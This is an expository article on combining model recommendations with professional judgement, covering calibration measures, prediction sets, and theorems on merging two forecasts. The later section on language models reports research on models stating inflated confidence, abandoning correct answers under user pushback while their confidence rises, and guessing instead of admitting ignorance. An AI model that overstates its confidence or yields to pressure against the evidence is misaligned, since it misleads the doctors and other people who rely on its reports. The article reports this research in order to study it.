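# Combining Machine Recommendations with Professional Judgement: Transparency, Calibration and Accountability

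## What a hybrid decision system is

A hybrid decision system combines a model's output with a person's judgement to reach one decision. Hospitals use such systems to diagnose patients, courts to decide whether to release defendants before trial, and banks to decide whether to grant credit. Suppose a 24-year-old man comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain. A model takes his age, temperature, blood count and the site of the pain from his record and estimates a 30% risk of appendicitis. The doctor has to decide whether to order a CT scan, which would probably show whether he has appendicitis but would expose the man to radiation and take a slot another patient may need.

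The 30% is the model's confidence value, the probability it assigns to the outcome it predicts. If the hospital has set the software to propose a scan for everyone above 20%, the recommendation, meaning the proposed answer for this one case, is "scan". The doctor has examined the patient and talked to him, so she may have her own reasons to agree or disagree.

### Meehl's question and the broken leg

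In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl posed the classic version of the problem by asking whether a specialist or a formula predicts better from the same facts about a person. "Clinical" here means any judgement a specialist makes in their head, and "statistical" means any rule that uses past rates to turn recorded facts into a forecast.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, date the earliest comparison between a formula and professional judgement to 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at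 predicting failure, and they made no prediction for many of the men. By 1954 there were about twenty such studies, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the people.

Later reviews had similar results. Of 136 studies that Grove and Meehl report, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the specialist, where a win meant a gap about as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of these studies, the specialists had more information than the formula. In one from 1943, college counsellors had interviews, personality scores and an eight-page questionnaire to help them predict students' grades. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high school record matched them for women and beat them for men. Of the 48 predictions covered by a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 52% favoured statistics, 38% were about even and 10% favoured clinicians, according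 to the summary in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025). The meta-analysis *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of the risk of criminal reoffending, and the tools again predicted better.

In medicine, the *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to their different thresholds for acting. A doctor who scans for appendicitis at a 10% risk and software that proposes a scan at 20% could agree on each patient's risk and still disagree about whether to scan many of them. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a missed appendicitis is compared with a needless scan, which accuracy figures don't measure.

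Meehl supplied the best-known exception to his own finding. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would lower the forecast to nearly zero, but the table has no entry for it. Similarly, in the emergency department, the patient mentions that surgeons abroad took out his appendix when he was nine. Nobody entered that in the record, so the model's estimate for appendicitis stays at 30%.

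Meehl granted that specialists might notice such things, but he replied that one can count how often they are right when they declare a case to be different. If they still do worse than the table, he argued, one should ignore the declaration. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he wrote. Recht argues that the formula has succeeded for so long because everyone in these studies agreed to score forecasts by their average, and when both sides have the same data, the best forecast for a group of identical records is the rate in that group.

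A doctor's departures from a formula improve its forecasts only to the extent that they reflect knowledge the formula lacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them have appendicitis. Each forecast is scored by its squared distance from the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well), so lower is better. A formula that forecasts 30% for everyone scores 0.21 on average. If a doctor raises half of the forecasts to 50% and lowers the other half to 10%, on hunches unrelated to who is ill, she scores 0.25. If she instead relies on a real fact missing from the records, and the illness rates in the two halves are in fact 50% and 10%, the same forecasts score 0.17.

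Some professionals do have that knowledge. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which a subset outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. When the researchers added facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and a pretrial officer's advice, they could predict those judges' decisions better, which suggests that the judges were using these facts. The same facts made the weaker judges' decisions harder to predict. The sample is small, and people who have extra information may not use it at the right moment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

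### Four ways to divide the work

Practitioners often answered Meehl by saying that they used both methods. Grove and Meehl rejected this answer because the two methods can disagree. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. A hybrid system therefore needs a way to settle disagreements, and there are four main ones.

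In the appendicitis case, the model advises and the doctor decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this the dominant arrangement. It relies entirely on the doctor to tell good advice from bad.

The hospital could instead have the doctor write down her answer before she sees the model's, and let a fixed rule combine the two. Berger and colleagues study one such rule, the "hybrid confirmation tree". If the doctor and the model agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second doctor, who hasn't seen the model's answer either, decides. These tiebreaks take up the second doctor's time. In the ten datasets Berger and colleagues examined, between 22% and 49% of cases needed one.

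Under deferral, a rule sends each case to either the model or a person, who then decides it alone. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hybrid systems, calls the component that sorts the cases an orchestrator. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) describes the common version, in which the machine has the primary role and passes on the cases where it is least certain. This saves labour, but if the model keeps the case of a patient who has no appendix, that fact will go unnoticed because no doctor is there to hear about it.

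In the last arrangement, one party decides and the other can only override the decision. Usually the machine's answer stands unless a person rejects it, which Punzi and colleagues call human oversight. On an organisation chart this can look identical to advice, but if the doctor does nothing, the scan goes ahead under override and not under advice. People can also hold the formal power to decide without exercising it. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, gives the example of the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Bank employees formally made the lending decisions but in practice always followed the score, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the score itself as the automated decision.

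### Transparency and calibration

Transparency means information that the user receives about the model, and the word covers three things that do different jobs.

One kind of information describes the system as a whole: which patients its developers trained it on, how often it is right, and where it tends to fail. This helps the doctor decide whether to consult the model. If the developers trained the model only on adults' records, she has little reason to rely on it for a child.

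A hybrid decision system can also show the model's confidence in the case at hand. A bare recommendation to "scan" looks the same whether the risk is 21% or 97%. With the number, the professional can judge how much her own examination could change the answer. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) calls access to the model's confidence "outcome transparency" and access to its reasoning "process transparency".

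An explanation of a single case might show that the patient's temperature and blood count raised the estimated risk. This is the most useful kind of information in "broken leg" cases, where the professional knows an important fact that the model lacks. A doctor who can see what went into the 30% risk estimate can also see what was left out. If earlier operations are not among the inputs, she knows that the estimate doesn't account for the patient's missing appendix, which she could not learn from a confidence value alone.

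A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the patients it gives a 30% chance of appendicitis, about 30 in 100 should turn out to have it. Checking this requires past cases with known outcomes, so a doctor cannot do it by looking at one patient. If 60 in 100 of those patients actually have appendicitis, the 30% figure will mislead her however clearly the display presents it.

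### Augmentation and synergy

Saying that a person and a model are "better together" can mean two things, which are often confused. Augmentation means that they do better together than the person alone, and synergy means that they do better together than either one alone. Suppose that over 100 patients a doctor alone reaches the right diagnosis in 80, the model alone in 88, and the doctor with the model's advice in 85. This is augmentation but not synergy, and a hospital that cared only about accuracy would do best to use the model alone. If the doctor and model together were right in 91 cases, there would be synergy, and removing either would reduce the number of correct diagnoses.

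Both results occur in practice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* In each study, clinicians gave an answer, saw a model's answer and then gave a final one. In a study of heart tracings (ECGs) with a simulated AI system, clinicians were right 59% of the time alone and 66% with the system's support, while the system alone was right 70% of the time. In a study of video clips of bowel lesions, endoscopists scored 77% alone and 80% with a real tool, which scored 73% alone. Across pooled experiments, the combination usually does worse than the better of the two alone, as in the ECG study. Turchi and colleagues call this shortfall the "synergy gap".

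Synergy, which many authors call complementarity, is a demanding but narrow standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a team error lower than that of either the human or the model alone, and they identify several limits. It can be computed only once the true outcomes are known, so it cannot guide a doctor's decision about a current patient. It is also relative, so a poor doctor and a poor model can have synergy and still perform poorly together. Finally, it does not account for the time and attention the gain required.

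### Two opposite errors

When a system with a decent model falls short of synergy, the cause is usually how people respond to its advice. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong recommendation when one's own judgement or evidence was right. The doctor who hears about the missing appendix but orders the scan anyway, because the software proposed it, shows this bias. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's recommendation when it is right. Barot describes 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes went back to human forecasts, even though these had up to twice the algorithm's error rate.

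The studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed recorded each clinician's answer before the advice arrived, so one can count how often clinicians rejected correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. In the ECG study, clinicians who were initially wrong stayed wrong despite correct advice in 102 of 173 cases (59%), while those who were initially right gave in to wrong advice in only 12 of 83 (14%), so aversion was the larger problem. The endoscopists showed the opposite pattern, rejecting correct advice in 23% of such cases and accepting wrong advice in 36%. Yet they were the group that reached synergy, because they corrected 827 answers after correct advice and spoiled 540 after wrong advice. Berger and colleagues' ten datasets look more like the ECG study. People accepted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer against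 wrong advice 80% of the time.

A warning that the model is often wrong may well reduce automation bias, but it also gives people a reason to reject good advice. Being better able to tell good advice from bad would help with both errors.

### The proposal

The proposal under examination promises that ability. Its supporters hold that professionals should use a model's recommendation only once it is transparent and calibrated. Calibration lets the doctor know how much weight 30% deserves in general, and transparency lets her see whether this patient is an exception. She can then follow the model unless she has something to add. Barot similarly holds that hybrid procedures work only if the person can fully assess the output. An article from 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, likewise argues that doctors should use a system's information critically, without dismissing it or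 following it blindly. The argument also has a moral side. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable for a decision, and it seems fair to hold her accountable only if she had the means to judge the model's recommendation.

This position is reasonable, but each part of it could fail. Even if the 30% estimate is accurate, the doctor may misread it or adjust it for a symptom already included in the model. A list of reasons could expose the missing appendix, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive, a danger that Campagner and colleagues raise about machine explanations. Accountability is also unclear, because the doctor signs the order for the scan, but the hospital chose the 20% threshold and the company that built the model left out earlier operations.

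## Measuring and correcting a model's confidence

A hospital can use past cases to check whether the appendicitis model's 30% estimate is accurate before any doctor relies on it. If it isn't accurate, the hospital can often correct the model's estimates without rebuilding the model.

### Ranking is not calibration

Let Y be 1 if a patient has appendicitis and 0 if not. The model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives,

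P(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if, among the patients it gives a probability p of having the illness, a share p have it. This must hold for every value of p, so a model that is accurate when it predicts 30% but not when it predicts 80% is not calibrated.

Discrimination, the ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones, is separate from calibration. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the probabilities affects the AUROC. Suppose a calibrated model gives three groups of patients probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and a programming error then halves them to 5%, 15% and 30%. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but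 software that recommends a scan above 20% now misses the middle group.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. If 20% of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, a model that gives every such patient a 20% chance of having it has no calibration error, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which of them to scan.

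Many modern models are miscalibrated as built. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the last step of a typical neural network rescales its raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1. These look like probabilities, but the rescaling does not ensure that they match real frequencies.

### Three measures

A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. The tester sorts predictions into bins by stated probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots one point per bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. When the stated probabilities are the model's confidence in its own answers, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence.

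Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60%, of which 55 are right. Both points fall below the diagonal, the first by 20 percentage points and the second by 5. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = (100/200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.125.

The model's confidence is therefore off by 12.5 points on average.

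The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the tester draws the bins. For example, a model might give 100 answers at 62% confidence and get 72 right, and give another 100 at 68% confidence and get 58 right. In a single bin from 60% to 70%, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. If the tester splits the bin at 65%, the ECE is 0.10. When a bin holds few predictions, chance alone can create a gap between confidence and accuracy. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 30%, anything from about 21 to 39 cases would be unremarkable.

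The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and it can be calculated without bins. It is the same measure used to compare the doctor's hunches with the formula's flat 30%. In the example, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, which averages 0.25 over the group. The answers at 60% also average 0.25. A model could get the same score by giving every answer 50%, so overconfidence has cancelled out the benefit of giving the safer answers a higher probability. If the stated probabilities had matched the actual accuracy of the two groups, 70% and 55%, the score would be 0.229.

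The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that forecasters expect the best (lowest) score when they report exactly what they believe. A model can lower its score either by being better calibrated or by being confidently right more often, so assessing calibration alone also requires the expected calibration error (ECE) or a reliability diagram.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling may be enough to correct a model whose probabilities are consistently too extreme. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a single number T, called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. Engineers choose the T that best fits cases the model did not train on. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it.

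In the example, the best divisor is about 2.6. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 2.20. Dividing by 2.6 gives 0.85, which converts back to a probability of 70%. The same steps turn 60% into 54%. The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.125 to about 0.006.

Temperature scaling does not change how a model ranks its answers, so it cannot correct a poor ranking. It also fails when a model is overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others, because a temperature that corrects the first group makes the second worse.

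### Why the size of the number matters

Suppose a missed appendicitis is nine times as bad as a needless scan. For a patient with risk p, scanning has an expected harm of 1 − p, since the scan is needless if the patient is healthy, and not scanning has an expected harm of 9p. Scanning is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 10%. By the same reasoning, the hospital that scans above 20% is treating a miss as only four times as bad as a needless scan.

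This rule is sound only if the model's probabilities match how often patients actually have appendicitis. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 5% risk, so the doctor scans none of them. If 5 have appendicitis, the misses total 45 units, compared with 95 for scanning everyone, so she was right not to scan. If the model is miscalibrated and 20 have it, the misses total 180 units, compared with 80 for scanning everyone. The model may still correctly rank these patients below everyone else, in which case its AUROC would not reveal the miscalibration.

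Calibration also lets people with different priorities share one model. Hullman and colleagues note that users who weigh errors differently from the model's developers can still apply their own trade-off to a calibrated probability. Many users, however, never choose a threshold. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, describes people keeping the software's default of 50% without checking that it suits their task. Using that default amounts to treating false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

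The "decision models" in that guide, which several companies launched in 2026, choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) began ranking them by a score that rewards calibrated confidence as well as right answers, and the best three got 72 or 73 out of 100. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 99.5 points, and a wrong answer scores 9.5 at 90% confidence and 37.5 at 50%. Artificial Analysis explains the score as the average payoff, over every possible confidence threshold, from accepting the model's answer when its confidence is above the threshold and sending the case elsewhere when it is below.

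### Prediction sets

A model can give the doctor a prediction set, which is a list of diagnoses built to include the correct one at a chosen rate, instead of a probability. The usual method is split conformal prediction. A hospital could use it as follows to get a rate of 90%.

1. It sets aside 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records the developers did not use for training.
2. For each patient, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A score of 0.1 means the model had put 90% on the right answer, and a score near 1 means it had almost ruled it out.
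3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The general rule is to multiply the number of cases plus one by the target rate and round up, here 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new patient, it computes the same score for every possible diagnosis and lists each one that scores no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns a patient probabilities of 55% for appendicitis, 25% for gastroenteritis, 12% for a kidney stone and 8% for an ovarian cyst, the list contains only the first two.

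The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score for their true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the hundred scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. However, a poor model produces longer lists, and in the extreme case a list of every diagnosis would always include the true one but be useless to the doctor.

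The 90% is an average over patients, not a guarantee for any one of them. Hullman and colleagues report that some applied papers still describe these lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee 90% for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data arise. The rate can also differ widely between groups. If the lists contain the true diagnosis for 828 of 900 adults (92%) and 72 of 100 children (72%), the overall rate is 90%, but the lists miss the true diagnosis for more than a quarter of the children.

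The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration patients. With only 99 patients, a particular hospital's rate will typically be about three percentage points above or below its target, and halving that error takes roughly four times as many patients.

A prediction set also leaves out information that a probability would give. The doctor in the example can't see that appendicitis is more than twice as likely as gastroenteritis, so she can't directly apply a 10% threshold. Experiments can test whether people decide better with sets.

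### Groups, sites and time

Ordinary calibration, like average coverage, can hold overall but fail within groups. Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance of appendicitis for each of 100 women and 100 men, and 40 of the women and 20 of the men have it. The estimate is accurate for the 200 patients together, but too low for the women and too high for the men.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups at once, including groups that overlap. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to the women, the over-65s and the diabetics, and a predicted risk of 30% should match a 30% outcome rate in all three groups. An algorithm can achieve this by repeatedly searching for a group and a probability level where predictions and outcomes disagree, and adjusting the predictions there. According to Hullman and colleagues, this takes so much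 data that it is impractical in common settings, such as choosing between a moderately large number of diagnoses. Someone also has to decide which groups to check, and the method can't protect a group that isn't recorded in the data.

A model that is calibrated for one population can be miscalibrated for another. For example, a model might be calibrated at a hospital where 20% of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, then used at a second hospital where only 10% do, because it also treats many milder cases. If appendicitis looks the same at both hospitals, a patient whose estimate was correctly 30% at the first has a true risk of about 16% at the second. The model may still rank patients by risk as well as before, but if the second hospital's policy is to scan only patients with a risk above 20%, the software will propose a scan for this patient that the policy would reject. A model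 for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, failed at new hospitals.

The same drift can happen within one hospital when it buys a new laboratory analyser or starts admitting different patients. Conformal prediction is also vulnerable, because its argument about ranks requires the old and new patients to come from the same population. Statisticians have developed versions that adjust the cut-off when recent lists miss the true answer too often. These versions depend on learning the true answer reasonably soon, which is easier for appendicitis than for a loan that may default in six years. A hospital therefore has to check calibration on its own patients before it starts using a model and for as long as it uses it.

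### Language models in 2026

The models in the examples so far produce a probability as their main output. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text, so testers get a confidence value from them in two main ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, though many companies do not make these available, or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

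ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked for a number. They put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered physical reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right with an ECE of 0.086, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 76.0% right with an ECE of 0.069. Their Brier scores both round to 0.103, because Gemini's extra right answers made up for its larger errors of confidence. The differences at the top are small compared with the variation between runs.

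Calibration errors are large for models further down the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69% of the questions correctly, but its Brier score of 0.213 was worse than the 0.1875 expected from picking answers at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Four other models also scored worse than 0.1875. The confidence of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, was off by 34 points on average. A single human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, answered 70.5% correctly and had a lower ECE (0.053) than any of the models.

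A model's calibration depends partly on how difficult the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science questions, as people tend to be. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age. Their confidence that the guess was within one year was 34%, but the probability based on official life tables was 10%. For a guess within twenty years, their confidence was 80% and the actual probability was 92%. Models built to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on this task, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

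Some of the overconfidence comes from training. Companies first train a language model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions. In Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense's *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), this second stage raised the accuracy of six openly available models by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised their expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The researchers also showed the models identical answers, labelled either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was labelled as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. A doctor who asks a chatbot how sure it is of its diagnosis may therefore get a higher figure than if she had proposed the diagnosis herself. The researchers improved calibration without retraining by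 presenting the model's answer as the user's.

Calibration can worsen during a conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, questions and then tried to talk it out of its answers. On one set of trivia questions, the ECE rose from 6% after the first reply to 26% after the second. The model switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and its confidence sometimes rose as it did so. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate small network to read confidence from the model's internal state, which reduced the ECE after the second reply to 2%. This method needs access to that internal state, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot would not normally have.

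Training can also lower the ECE without making confidence more useful. Wang and colleagues sampled three open models and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%, with high values common even for wrong answers. When they trained one of the models with a reward based on the Brier score, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, so its confidence was better calibrated on average but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Both measures improved when they first trained the model on examples spread across the whole range of confidence. The target for each example combined how often the model solved that question with whether this answer was right. For a question it solved 60% of the time, a right answer got a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%.

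These studies used models older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. For the newest models, there are cruder figures on how often they guess when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business, in which a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The rate ranges from 0% for a model that always admits ignorance to 100% for one that always guesses.

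Rates differ widely among the leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of all questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and declines most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% correctly and about 12% wrongly. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, the same trade-off that sets the threshold for a scan.

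### Accurate numbers and good decisions

Overall scores can mislead a hospital about its own decisions because they give the same weight to errors at every level of risk. A doctor who scans patients with a risk above 10% will scan at both 70% and 90%, so the overconfident model in the worked example could have an ECE of 0.125 without changing any of her scans. A model that gives 8% when the true risk is 12% has a much smaller error, but it would lead her to send home patients she should have scanned. Averaging over every threshold, as Artificial Analysis does, is reasonable for a public ranking, but a hospital with one threshold should look most closely at the predictions near it.

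Counting how often the final diagnosis was right does not solve this. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who assesses a photograph of a patient's skin. The visible features most often indicate melanoma, a dangerous cancer, so she acts on that diagnosis, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Her decision was still the best one available given what she could see. Even if psoriasis had been more likely, following up a possible melanoma could have been right, because a delay would do so much harm.

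Tests of the model alone also leave out what the doctor knows. If she finds the patient's abdomen rigid, appendicitis becomes more likely, but how far she should raise the model's 30% estimate depends on how much of that finding the temperature and blood count already reflect. She may be unable to tell, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

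## What mathematics shows about combining two judgements

If a doctor cannot tell how much of her own finding the model has already counted, better calibration will not solve the problem. Mathematicians have studied an idealised version of this problem that rules out human weakness as a cause of failure. In it, the doctor and the model are both perfectly calibrated, the doctor never tires, and the only task is to combine two probabilities into one answer.

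### A table of 130 patients

Suppose a doctor and a model each estimate the probability of appendicitis for the same 130 patients, without seeing the other's estimates, and every estimate is either 90% or 40%.

| Patients | Model's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Patients who have appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | 12 |

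The model estimates a 90% chance of illness for 100 patients, of whom 90 are ill, and a 40% chance for 30 patients, of whom 12 are ill, so it is perfectly calibrated. The table is symmetric, so the doctor is too. If an estimate above 50% counts as "ill" and one below as "healthy", each of them alone is right about 90 of the patients given 90% and 18 of those given 40%, or 108 in total.

An obvious way to combine the two judgements is to follow the more confident one, meaning the one further from 50%. In the 20 cases where they disagree, this rule follows the 90% estimate over the 40% one and answers "ill", which is wrong every time. It gives 98 correct answers in total, ten fewer than either judgement alone. Averaging the two estimates gives 65% in those 20 cases, so the answer is again "ill" and the total is still 98.

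Someone who had the whole table could get at most 122 right, by answering "ill" when the doctor and the model give the same probability and "healthy" when they differ. "Ill" is the better answer even when both give 40%, because 12 of those 20 patients are ill. Knowing that each party is calibrated isn't enough to work out this rule. The model's 90% is accurate on average over 100 patients, but the true rate is 100% among those to whom the doctor also gives 90% and zero among those to whom she gives 40%.

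### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that take probabilities from two or more calibrated agents and return yes or no. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate agent on any set of cases. This is a weak requirement, yet they prove that every reliable rule in effect always follows the same agent. A rule that sometimes contradicts the doctor and sometimes contradicts the model will therefore be less accurate than both on some set of patients.

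The proof builds such a set from two batches of patients. The first batch starts with 30 healthy patients to whom the model gives a 90% chance of illness and the doctor 40%. The rule "follow the more confident" sides with the model on these patients, so it gets all 30 wrong, while the doctor gets them right. To keep the model's 90% calibrated, the proof adds 270 ill patients to whom the model also gives 90% and whom the doctor recognises as ill with certainty. To keep the doctor's 40% calibrated, it adds 20 ill patients to whom she gives 40% and whom the model recognises as ill with certainty. Of these 320 patients, the doctor gets 300 right, the model 290 and the rule at most 290. In a second batch with the roles swapped, the rule gets fewer right than the model. Over both batches, the doctor and the model each get 590 of 640 right, and the rule gets at most 580.

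The same rule for combining two estimates can help with one set of patients and hurt with another. On the 130 patients in the table, answering "ill" only when both estimates are above 50% gets 118 right, compared with 108 for either party alone, so it counts as synergy. If ill and healthy are swapped throughout the table, so that 90% becomes 10% and 40% becomes 60%, both parties are still calibrated and still get 108 right, but the rule gets 98. A hospital would have to know which of the two tables its patients resemble, and the estimates alone don't contain that information.

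Peng and colleagues allow one exception, for an agent who is certain. If a calibrated doctor gives some patients a 0% chance of being ill, none of them is ill, whatever the model predicts. A hospital can therefore follow the doctor when she is certain and the model otherwise, and lose nothing. Examples include the patient who had an appendix removed years ago and Meehl's professor with the broken leg. The exception does not cover a doctor who is 95% sure, because the true rate may be far from 95% among the patients on whom she and the model disagree. Real people are also sometimes certain and wrong, so someone should still count how often their exceptions prove right, as Meehl demanded.

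The theorem shows that a bad set of patients exists for each rule, but not how often a hospital would meet one. It also assumes that the rule is fixed and that answers are scored as right or wrong. Tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the doctor or the model would, on average, score halfway between the two, so its average score can't fall below the worse one or rise above the better one. Peng and colleagues point out that averaging the two estimates is safe if the hospital scores them by squared error. On the 130 patients, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.115 but reduces the number of right answers from 108 to 98, so a hospital that looked only at the Brier score would adopt averaging and make ten more wrong diagnoses.

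### When a gain is possible

Combining judgements does work in some fields, and Peng and colleagues trace the successes to two features that their theorem leaves out. Some successes come from judges who err independently. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 78% of the time. A doctor and a model that both rely on the same temperature and blood count do not err independently. Other successes come from learning from past cases which judge tends to be right when the two disagree.

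*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a forecaster who has only part of that pattern. She knows her own record and how the model's forecasts relate to hers, but has only a minimum figure for how closely the model's forecasts track the truth. She can be sure of a gain if her errors and the model's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. To achieve it, she removes from the model's forecast whatever she could have predicted from her own, then moves her estimate a small step in the direction of the remainder.

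With positively correlated errors, a gain is certain only if

shared error < (minimum link between model and truth) × (share of her own signal's variance that is noise).

Apart from the share, the two quantities in the inequality are covariances. The right-hand side shrinks as the forecaster improves, so a good forecaster can tolerate very little shared error. A forecaster who knew the full joint pattern would not face this limit and could benefit from any relevant information she lacked.

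Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation, using OpenAI's GPT-5 models from 2025. It was 0.96 against 7,383 human forecasts on a public forecasting benchmark, and 0.22 against human forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. Both correlations are on the difficult side. Prompting the model to reason as a contrarian lowered them to 0.50 and −0.34. On the experiments, this prompt raised the model's squared error by about a quarter but produced the best combined forecast of any prompt they tried, with an error 6% below that of the human forecasts after optimal rescaling. A less accurate adviser can therefore be more useful, though the gain was small and the correlation turned negative only with this prompt on this set of questions.

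The doctor and the model could also exchange estimates more than once. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, analyse conversations in which two parties with different facts take turns to state and revise a prediction without sharing those facts. The parties can reach agreement and still predict less accurately than their combined facts would allow. Suppose a disease is present when exactly one of two markers is present, and each marker is an independent coin toss. If the doctor is given one marker and the model the other, both will estimate 50% and have no reason to revise, although the two markers together would show whether the patient has the disease.

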